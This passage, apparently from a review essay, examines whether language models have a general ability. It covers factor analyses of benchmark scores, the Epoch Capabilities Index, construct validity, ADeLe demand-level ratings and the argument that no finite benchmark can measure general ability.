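4. Among the sums that don't correlate with the first component, find the one that varies most. This second component has weights of −0.38, −0.38 and 0.84 and accounts for another 15%. It is high for models that plan better than their overall level would suggest.
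5. Repeat the analysis on random numbers in a table of the same size, and keep only the components that are clearly larger than the random ones. Statisticians call this check parallel analysis.

All three weights in the first component are positive, so a model can raise its score on the component by improving on any of the tests. Researchers usually interpret such a component as general ability, but five models are far too few to establish that. Random scores for five models on three tests would produce a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average.

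Factor analysis separates what a test shares with the others from what is specific to it, including chance error. It assumes that each standardised score is a loading multiplied by the model's level on a hidden factor, plus a remainder unrelated to the other tests. With one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.89 for law and chemistry and 0.67 for planning therefore reproduce the correlations in the example (0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8, and 0.89 × 0.67 is about 0.6). The average of the squared loadings is the share of variance that the factor explains, here 68%. The general dimension therefore accounts for 78% or 68% of the variance in the same table, depending on the method.

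The number of tests also affects the figure. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, the first principal component accounts for

(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

of the variance. With r at 0.5, that is 60% for five tests and 54% for twelve. Five tests with no correlation at all would still give 20%.

### How strong the general factor is

Ilić and Gignac took their 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in March 2024. Correlations between the 12 test scores averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.35 to 0.99. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed a newer set of 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and also found one general factor. Krakauer's data covered a longer period but far fewer models, only 19 of which had complete scores on five benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed more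 recent and more varied benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (factor analysis) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% (factor analysis) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (principal components) |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% (principal components) |

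The percentages are not directly comparable, because the methods and numbers of tests differ. But in all four analyses, a model's general level explains about half or more of the variation in its scores. The average correlation in Ilić and Gignac's data is well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people.

Part of that difference may come from the tests. A test with thousands of items has little chance error to weaken its correlations, and people can't sit through tests that long. When Ilić and Gignac used only their six shortest tests, with up to 53 items each, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests were also alike, since all used text and none measured visual ability, short-term memory or speed. The models may have been alike too. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed those that looked redundant, partly by comparing names, but models with quite different names can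 be lightly modified versions of the same original.

The general factor was clearer in these data than any structure below it. Ilić and Gignac expected the 12 tests to fall into four groups, for fluid reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, as theories of human abilities suggest, but a statistical model with those groups produced impossible values. HellaSwag, which they classed as a test of fluid reasoning, correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but at only 0.45 with a set of elementary mathematics questions that they also classed as fluid reasoning. The only group they found below the general factor combined knowledge and reading. The tests may have been mislabeled, since the task in both HellaSwag and that reading test is to find the best completion of a short everyday passage. Either way, the human ability a test was supposed to measure was a poor guide to how models would do on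 it.

In an earlier paper, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hernández-Orallo and two colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Some of the disagreement about the number of factors comes from the choice of tests. The language-modelling factor consisted mainly of direct tests of text prediction, which Ilić and Gignac's set did not include. Burnell's team also had fewer models than factor analysis normally requires, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method as a check.

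Tests of the same subject correlate only a little more strongly than tests of different subjects. Epoch AI sorted about 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and compared how each pair of benchmarks ranks the models. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. A coding benchmark is therefore a fairly good guide to how models will rank in mathematics.

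The variation left after removing the general component can still reflect real differences between models. In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component was only borderline significant by parallel analysis. It had positive weights on agentic benchmarks, in which a model operates a computer or carries out office work step by step, and negative weights on benchmarks of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the author named it "Claudiness". The negative weights mean that Claude models were worse at mathematics than other models with the same general level, not that they are bad at it.

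Haznitrama and colleagues wanted tests that measured something besides the general factor, so they adapted three from neuropsychology. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out the missing picture in a grid. In the second test, the test-taker looks for tokens hidden in boxes and must remember or work out which boxes are already empty. The third is a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Ten models took all three, and the 156-model factor analysis included none of these tests.

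A model's average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on 11 standard benchmarks, but the picture version of Raven's matrices alone correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. The picture version correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, though only six models had scores on both. The 0.09 comes from ten models and has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.57 to 0.68, so visual reasoning may well have a moderate connection to the general factor. Still, the factor summarises the benchmarks that people usually run, so an ability that few of them measure can vary largely independently of it.

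### Models that improve together over time

Newer models are usually better than older ones at nearly everything, and this alone can create a positive manifold. Suppose two skills have nothing to do with each other, but developers improve both of them every year. Across a set of models, the improvement with release date gives each score a variance of 200, and other causes, different for each skill, add 50. The scores then correlate at

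200 ÷ (200 + 50) = 0.8.

If we subtract the trend, the correlation is 0. The two skills would look closely related in a table of models from 2019 to 2025 but unrelated in a table of models released in a single month.

Epoch AI warns that the range of models tested affects its own correlations. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart in ability will rank the same way on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those on other tests.

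Krakauer tried to remove the trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. All ten correlations between his five benchmarks stayed positive, and he reports that their mean fell only from 0.82 to 0.71. However, 0.82 appears to be the mean for a different set of eight benchmarks. The first principal component explains 90% of the variance in the original scores on the five benchmarks, which implies a mean correlation of about 0.87, so the fair comparison is between 0.87 and 0.71.

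That fall understates the influence of release date, because subtracting the trend also removes much of the variation in scores. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each of Krakauer's benchmarks. If it accounted for 60% in all of them, the original correlation would be 0.88, with 0.60 from release date and 0.28 (0.4 × 0.71) from everything else. On this estimate, release date accounted for about two thirds of the original correlation.

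That two thirds could still reflect generality. If developers had found a way to raise one underlying ability year after year, all the scores would share a trend for that reason, and subtracting that trend would discard good evidence of generality. Krakauer's calculation does establish that models from the same period also differ in a general way, so the release date can't be the whole explanation.

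The most obvious remaining cause is computing power. Companies release large and small models in the same month, and the large ones tend to be better at most things. Ilić and Gignac drew their sample from a pool of models that were mostly submitted within a few months of each other, so release dates can explain relatively little of the correlations they found. But the models ranged from about 100 million parameters (the values adjusted in training) to more than 100 billion. The number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and the gains were steepest up to about ten billion parameters.

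Whether this counts against generality depends on whether the extra computation improves some process that a model uses for every subject or only lets the model store more about each subject separately.

Detrending also doesn't remove the effects of shared training data. Language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and a developer who adds a large library of textbooks may improve a model's law and chemistry scores together, even if nothing the model learns about one subject helps with the other.

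Developers' spending priorities can have the same effect. Suppose one company spends $10 million on training problems in law and the same amount on problems in chemistry, while a smaller rival spends $1 million on each. The first company's model will probably lead in both subjects. Across many such companies, performance in law and chemistry would correlate on any given date, even though each company paid separately for improvements in each subject.

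### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer claims that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024, then weakened as developers built more specialised systems. He grouped the models into four periods and analysed their scores on MMLU, school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval).

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
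| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last row is weak evidence because the first component would also explain about 60% of the variance in random scores for four models on four tests. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. In the seven analyses where he could run a permutation test, which shuffles the scores to see what chance would produce, the first component was always significant and the second never was.

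He puts more weight on the two middle periods, for which he could add GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Between these periods, with seven models in each, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%, a decline he calls real. It corresponds to a fall in the mean correlation from about 0.90 to 0.71. With so few models, chance would produce a gap at least that large for one pair of tests about 40% of the time. Averaging over ten pairs helps only a little, because all of them use the same few models.

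A decline would also be expected for two reasons that don't involve specialisation. First, the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, so shared improvement would have inflated the earlier figure more. Krakauer argues that the release date hardly matters within a period of a few months, but the earlier period was longer than that. Second, the models' average score rose from 59% to 80%, and scores near the top of a test have less room to vary. Models may still have become more specialised since 2024, but we can't tell from these data.

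Krakauer also subtracts the first component from all 19 models' scores, finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, and concludes that models gain in one area at the expense of another. Much of this follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one test requires negative ones elsewhere. Five remainders of equal variance that add up to zero must correlate at −0.25 on average, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The exceptions are more informative, because competition mathematics and graduate science still correlate at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, so each pair probably has something in common beyond the general factor.

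### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the correlations between benchmarks to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, such as an old model that fails every item on a new benchmark and a new model that has outgrown the old ones. Epoch AI describes an index built from 41 benchmarks. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

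score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that says how sharply the benchmark separates stronger from weaker models. The link function σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). It turns a difference of 0 into a score of 50%, a difference of 1 into 73% and a difference of 2 into 88%.

Suppose every slope is 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on it, so the old model's capability is 0. A middling model scores 73% on the same benchmark, so its capability is 1. It scores 27% on a harder benchmark, which puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 2. A new model scores 88% on the harder benchmark, which puts it two units above its difficulty, so the new model's capability is 4. We can compare the old and new models, even though they have no benchmark in common,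 because the middling model was tested on both benchmarks.

For the real index, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. An old model's value can change slightly when new results arrive, even if nobody has retested it.

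The ECI is poor evidence of generality by itself, because its method assumes that one number can describe each model. The evidence comes from how well that number reproduces the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that the median benchmark had a correlation of 0.90 with the index, and the weakest had a correlation of only 0.46. However, Epoch AI had used all of these benchmarks to calculate the index.

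The index is also a limited measure of breadth. Epoch AI requires results on only four benchmarks before it gives a model an ECI, so two models can get the same score from entirely different tests. A model that excels in one speciality may get a low ECI. Epoch publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity to show some of these differences. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

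### Why its intervals depend on the model

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that these equal intervals come from the assumed link function, and that other functions can fit the scores just as well.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the steps from 50% to 88% and from 88% to 98% are equal under the logistic curve, at two units each. The cumulative normal curve has a very similar S shape, but under it the second step is about 22% smaller than the first. If each benchmark can have its own curve shape, the scores determine only the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between them.

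*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that estimated capability rises linearly over time. The method uses no information about dates or computing power, so progress is not built into the estimates, but a trend that is straight under one link function might curve under another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* concedes that the choice of function wouldn't change the broad picture much, since a model's ECI correlates at about 0.97 with its rank.

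The choice of benchmarks is a greater concern in the essay. Many new ones have appeared since 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. The reasoning models released from late 2024 onward are also strongest in these areas. The ECI started rising faster in 2024, and some of that acceleration could come from the change in benchmarks.

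Epoch looked for the same acceleration elsewhere and found it in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in the length of tasks that models can complete, but not in WeirdML, a coding benchmark. The essay suggests that the first two share the same shift toward harder reasoning tests, but describes the case as far from conclusive. The acceleration may be real, but as coding and mathematics make up more of the index, a rise in "general" capability increasingly reflects improvement in those two areas.

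### Four abilities and human test-takers

A September 2026 version of the ECI gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. It also includes nine kinds of human test-taker, from the average person to a committee of experts. Most people get almost perfect scores on abstract puzzles such as the first ARC-AGI benchmark, but non-experts do no better than chance on GPQA. Many models do well on GPQA and poorly on the puzzles. A single number for ability can't explain both patterns, because whoever had the higher number would have to do better on both tests.

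In this version, each benchmark has four positive weights that set how much it depends on each ability. The expected score is calculated from the weighted sum of the test-taker's abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty, and its minimum is the score that guessing would earn. The developers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | The best models at the end of August 2026 |
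|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science questions | Above all nine human groups |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and freelance tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question answering | General-knowledge and reading tests from before 2024 | Unknown, because they never took these tests |

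The developers had results for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test-taker. Many different sets of abilities can explain so few scores, and at first, repeated runs of the same calculation gave different answers. The developers therefore added the assumptions that more expert groups of people are at least as good as less expert ones at everything, and that each new model in a family is likely to improve on the last.

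With those assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four abilities but placed people differently on them. Six runs gave the comparisons in the table. The other four fit the scores equally well, but put the best models below the average person in fluid intelligence and considerably higher relative to people in agentic capabilities than the table shows. A reader who saw only one solution could be misled about how models compare with people, and more runs can't show which solution is right without more data.

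The evidence for more than one ability is stronger than the evidence for these particular four. When the developers left out some scores and predicted them from the rest, the four-ability version did far better than a one-ability version. Part of that advantage probably comes from including people, whose strengths and weaknesses differ so much from those of models, so there could still be a strong general factor among models alone. The four-ability version provides little evidence about whether models' abilities naturally rise together, because its second assumption already favours improvement from one release to the next.

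### One underlying ability or many

Epoch AI proposes two explanations for the dominant general component. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise this ability, which improves everything. In the "contingent" one, there are many separate abilities, and work on one doesn't help with the others. Customers want models that can do a bit of everything, so developers pay to improve every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

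Taken literally, neither is right. If models had only one ability to improve, GPT-4o could hardly have gained 13 points over GPT-4-Turbo in mathematics on MMLU-Pro while making no gain in law. The Claude models' strength in agentic work, without matching strength in mathematics, also suggests that developers can improve some abilities more than others. Epoch's analysis calls this only a bit of evidence for the contingent view, which is fair because the component behind it barely passes its significance test.

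Early large language models beat specialised systems at many language tasks after training mainly to predict the next word of ordinary web text. They did not need separate training for each task, so some of the improvement from predicting text must have carried over to those tasks.

The balance between the two may also change as training methods change. Epoch AI considers the heavy spending on specialised training data, such as simulated work environments for particular industries, to be stronger evidence for the contingent view than Claudiness is. If improving general ability were enough to improve every skill, companies would have little reason to buy data for each industry. But the spending only shows that companies expect the data to help with its own industry. Practising accounting might also make a model better at planning any long task, and its developer would have good reason to buy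 the data whether or not it did.

The two explanations differ most in their predictions for neglected areas. If the deep explanation is mostly right, a model with a high general score should also do well at tasks no developer has worked on. If the contingent explanation is mostly right, the correlations hold for areas with paying customers and popular benchmarks but could be much weaker elsewhere, such as in the land law of a small country. General scores would then keep rising only as long as developers could pay for each improvement, and progress in one area would give little reason to expect progress in an area nobody was paying for.

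Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that models can't have seen, to see whether scores on it correlate with the general component. Outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they can't see its training data. The benchmarks that attract attention are also often the ones on which leading models do badly, so a collection of famous "unusual" tests would make the correlation look weaker than it is. The picture version of Raven's matrices is close to the kind of test Epoch AI suggests, and scores on it barely correlated with the general average, but ten models are too few to draw a conclusion.

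Even a good correlation on an unusual test could reflect either general ability or better training data, since richer developers might have better data on obscure subjects too. A more direct test is to train a model on one skill and measure whether another skill improves without being trained.

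## Tests of validity and prediction on new tasks

Correlations show which scores rise and fall together, but not what the tests measure. Scores on two reasoning tests could correlate because both tests measure reasoning, or because both favour models that are good at multiple choice. Evidence of construct validity is needed to tell which explanation is right. Anyone who uses a battery to claim breadth needs evidence that the tests in each area measure the ability the area is named after, as well as evidence for what the total score measures.

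### Four kinds of evidence

Content validity is the degree to which a test covers all the important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest that developers often use to test language models, covers mathematical ability incompletely. Contestants can't use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. *Measuring what Matters* points out that results on such problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models have struggled with.

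Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree, and discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked both by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, using four capability concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, and seven safety concepts, such as bias. They then calculated how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed in ranking the models.

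Scores on benchmarks of the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. Some of the benchmarks may be bad tests, or their designers may have defined the concept in different but reasonable ways, and the correlations can't show which.

Models' rankings on two benchmarks of the same capability were often no more alike than their rankings on benchmarks of different capabilities. High scores on both "knowledge" and "reasoning" benchmarks therefore don't necessarily show that a model has two distinct abilities.

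Gignac and Szodorai equate general intelligence with correlations between abilities, so they could read this result as a sign of general ability. But the correlations could also come from the way the tests are built. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed separating these explanations by measuring each ability with more than one method. These hypothetical correlations illustrate what to look for.

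| Pair of tests | If ability matters most | If format matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by multiple choice, reasoning by free answer | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Reasoning by multiple choice, knowledge by multiple choice | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Reasoning by multiple choice, knowledge by free answer | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The middle column is compatible with a general factor, since even tests of different abilities correlate at 0.5. In the last column, a model's results depend more on the kind of answer it has to give than on the subject. Desai and colleagues found some cases of this, in which benchmarks with similar designs agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept.

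They also found benchmarks that seem to be mislabeled. BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, is supposed to measure bias. But ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model, so a company could present an improvement in reasoning as a reduction in bias.

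Predictive validity is how well a score predicts performance elsewhere. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 79.8% on the AIME. Someone who knew only that figure would have to give the model the same chance of solving every AIME problem, easy or hard. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, use this example to argue that averages are poor predictors of performance on individual problems and on other mathematics tests.

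### How often benchmark designers look for evidence

For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 expert reviewers examined how designers justify their benchmarks. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini narrowed those to 522, and the reviewers chose the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

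| Feature | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Takes items only from readily available data | 12.3% |
| Takes some items from readily available data | a further 27.0% |
| Samples at least some items at random from a defined set of tasks | 17.1% |
| Compares results with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
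| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Offers some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Of the definitions that designers gave, 47.8% were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 61.2% defined the ability they measured as a combination of several parts. *Measuring what Matters* recommends measuring such parts separately, and fine-grained scores are useful in a broad battery for the same reason.

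The last row of the table is generous, because the reviewers counted an article if its authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But only about a third of the designers had made the most basic check of convergent validity, which is to compare their results with similar benchmarks, and that gap is too large to be explained by disagreement between reviewers.

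### Rating what each question demands

Zhou and colleagues developed ADeLe (annotated demand levels) to predict a model's success on individual questions. They released it as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Co-author José Hernández-Orallo's earlier measure of generality needed a scale of difficulty that would work across subjects, and ADeLe offers 18 such scales.

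Each scale has a rubric that describes levels of demand from 0 (none) to 5+, with three sample questions for each level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge, divided into fields such as natural sciences and everyday customs. The other two cover atypicality, which is how unlikely a question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, and volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to answer it.

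In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To answer correctly where Sally will look for the marble, a person must understand that she has a false belief about where it is. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The levels are meant to be logarithmic. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues define a level L question as one that needs a group of 10^L people for a 95% chance that at least one answers correctly. If people answer independently, about 26% could answer a level 1 question, 3% a level 2 question and 0.3% a level 3 question.

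GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. The questions and their ratings form the ADeLe battery.

### From ratings to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues gave the battery to 15 language models, ranging from OpenAI's weak Babbage-002 to its reasoning model o1. To measure one ability, they plotted the share of questions a model got right at each level of demand. But a chemistry question might also need advanced mathematics, so a model could fail it despite knowing the chemistry. So when they measured natural science at level 3, they kept only questions whose other demands were at level 3 or below.

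They fitted a falling logistic curve to these points, the same kind of curve the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. A model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 questions. With a slope of 1, the model would get 79% of level 3 questions and 33% of level 5 questions right.

An average score depends on the mix of questions in a test, but an ability score should not. Llama answered 62% of the test's 3,785 questions correctly. If each of the 699 level 5 questions appeared 500 times, its average would fall below 40%. The share it answered correctly at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability score of 4.3. Unlike a score from factor analysis, the ability score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

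A model's profile is its full set of 18 abilities. In these profiles, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning models had an advantage in logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds rests on only about 300 questions.

Ability scores above 5 need particular caution because the battery has few questions that hard, and the best models still got many of its level 5 questions right. Zhou and colleagues therefore assume that success falls to zero by level 20 and give that assumption half the total weight when they fit the curve. An ability score of 6 or 7 depends heavily on this assumption.

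### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

Researchers can also use the ratings to check a benchmark before testing any model on it. A benchmark should include a wide range of demands for the ability it is meant to measure, which Zhou and colleagues call sensitivity. It should also make few other demands, which they call specificity. Many of the 20 benchmarks lacked one or both.

- The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to measure logical reasoning. Its questions also make considerable demands on nearly every other ability, so a low score could have many causes.
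- TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA test reasoning about time, but each covers only a narrow range of difficulty. They can't separate models whose abilities lie above or below that range.
- ChemLLMBench and OmniMath do make high demands on knowledge of their subjects, chemistry and mathematics.
- MMLU-Pro covers a wide range of levels on many scales, which suits a broad test but makes its total hard to interpret.

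The battery as a whole also tests little understanding of other minds or spatial reasoning. Most of its questions are at level 0 for each, so a model could do very well overall with little of either ability. Zhou and colleagues chose the benchmarks to represent AI research, mainly from the proceedings of six conferences in 2024, so these gaps reflect what researchers usually test.

### Predicting success on new questions

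A model's profile is enough for simple predictions. For example, a model with an ability of 4 in logic and 2 in chemistry will probably fail a question that needs level 3 logic and level 4 chemistry, and the profile suggests that better knowledge of chemistry would help. But Zhou and colleagues make their main predictions with a separate program for each model, called an assessor. They train it on the model's past successes and failures to predict the model's chance of success from a question's 18 ratings and its unguessability, which is the chance that a guesser would be wrong.

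They compared the assessor based on ratings with two others. One represents the words of each question as a list of numbers, and the other is a small Llama model trained on the full text. Training the Llama assessor took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while training the one based on ratings took four seconds on a laptop chip once GPT-4o had rated the questions.

A good assessor should give higher chances of success to the questions that the model will get right. Researchers measure this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The assessor should also be well calibrated, so that the model succeeds on about 70% of the questions given a 70% chance. An assessor that predicted the model's average accuracy for every question would be well calibrated on familiar material but would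 have an AUROC of 0.5.

These are the preprint's averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates.

| Questions to predict | Measure | Demand ratings | Word numbers | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | Calibration error | 1.1 points | 3.2 points | 4.3 points |
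| Tasks left out of training | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration error | 2.2 points | 4.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| | Calibration error | 3.7 points | 11.4 points | 12.1 points |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than the trained Llama at separating successes from failures, though they were much better calibrated. The ratings' advantage grew on new benchmarks. The word-based assessor did worse than chance on these, probably because words associated with success in one benchmark led to wrong predictions in another.

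How well results on new benchmarks could be predicted varied between models, which an average hides. The ratings predicted GPT-4o's results with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for the trained Llama, but for o1, the strongest model, the figures were only 0.71 and 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute the o1 result to a shortage of very hard questions, which would be a greater problem for the much stronger models of 2026. They propose extending the scales to 10+.

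It is also unclear how much of the predictive success comes from measuring abilities. Zhou and colleagues report in the supplement that atypicality, volume and unguessability alone gave fairly good predictions. All three can change a question's difficulty without changing the ability it tests. For example, a model that does each simple addition correctly 95% of the time will get all ten sums in a set right about 60% of the time, although the set needs no more mathematical ability than a single sum. They conclude that extra demands of this kind prevent popular benchmarks from measuring what they are supposed to.

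An assessor can predict well partly by detecting long or easily guessed questions. Using six of the 19 measures lowered predictive power by only 0.01 to 0.03 on average, so the full set is also weak evidence for 18 distinct abilities. Good prediction supports using the scores, but it doesn't prove that each scale measures the ability it is named after.

### How far to trust ratings by a language model

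GPT-4o, a language model, made all of the nearly 290,000 ratings because having people make them would have been too expensive. Five people first rated a sample of questions, then discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

The preprint describes this 0.86 as an index of agreement in one place and as a correlation in another, but a high correlation doesn't require agreement. If GPT-4o rated every question one level higher than people did, its ratings would still correlate perfectly with theirs. An assessor could learn to allow for this error, so the predictions might be no less accurate, but the claim that each level has a fixed meaning would be wrong.

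GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and it answered about 29% of the questions incorrectly, so it rated some 4,600 questions that it had failed. Moayeri and colleagues found that GPT-4o could usually name the skills needed for questions it got wrong, but judging the level of skill needed requires finer distinctions. A rater that misunderstands a hard problem may underestimate its difficulty.

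GPT-4o's results were easier to predict than any other model's. This doesn't seem to be only because GPT-4o's ratings of the questions reflect its own weaknesses, since it was also the most predictable model for the two assessors that didn't use the ratings, at least on familiar tasks.

Ratings of atypicality have a different weakness, because GPT-4o can only estimate whether a question was in another model's training data. A low rating is a reason to suspect contamination, but not proof of it. The ratings also can't capture small changes in wording. Two versions of a question would normally get the same ratings, even if a model answers only one correctly.

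### Separating size from ability

ADeLe estimates a model's abilities from that model's answers. In his Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Othniel Kearns compares ways of estimating abilities from many models at once. He argues that both usual methods leave something out.

Psychologists' latent factor models, such as the one Ilić and Gignac used, account for measurement error but not for the size of the language model being tested, so their main factor can be little more than a measure of size.

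Computer scientists start from scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as models get larger. One version, called observational scaling laws, reduces benchmark scores to a few components and uses those to predict performance on other tasks. This method ignores measurement error, so the components also reflect the peculiarities of the benchmarks used to derive them. Kearns finds that the main component is again largely a proxy for model size.

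His own method, the structured capabilities model, combines the two. In simplified form, it is

ability = b × log(size) + other influences,

score = loading × ability + error.

The number b measures how much an ability improves with model size, and a loading measures how strongly a test depends on an ability. Suppose size alone would give a model an ability of 3, but its scores fit an ability of 3.8. The method attributes the extra 0.8 to influences other than size, such as better training data, rather than to error.

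Kearns fitted all three methods to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. His method fitted the data better than the factor models on measures that penalise complexity, and it produced no dominant factor that merely tracked model size. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis more accurately than the scaling-law method did.

Models may still have a general ability despite the loss of the dominant factor, since greater size may itself improve something that a model uses for every task. The better predictions are stronger evidence for Kearns's method, though they cover a narrow range. The left-out tasks came from the same collection as the others, BIG-Bench Hard, so they were more familiar than ADeLe's left-out benchmarks. His method also requires each model's size, which companies often keep secret for their leading models.

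Kearns hopes that many imperfect benchmarks together can give a reliable estimate of an ability, because their errors will average out. This works if the errors are independent: if ten tests each have a random error of 6 points, their average has an error of about 2. But if contamination raises every score by 6 points, the average is also 6 points too high, however many tests there are.

### The argument that no finite benchmark can stand for general ability

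Better methods of analysis wouldn't resolve the objection that Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) raise in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book in which Sesame Street's Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a Tall Hall and a room for carrots. Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds the world outside.

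They aim the argument at benchmarks of general vision or language ability and set AGI aside. But if it works for language, it should also work for general intelligence, which is broader. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A benchmark is a finite set of data that particular people collected in a particular context.
2. Its designers usually choose tasks for convenience, and not from a theory of the ability or a systematic survey of its uses.
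3. General ability concerns an open-ended range of tasks and contexts, so adding more data can't complete the set.
4. Therefore a score on a benchmark can't measure general ability, however large the benchmark is.

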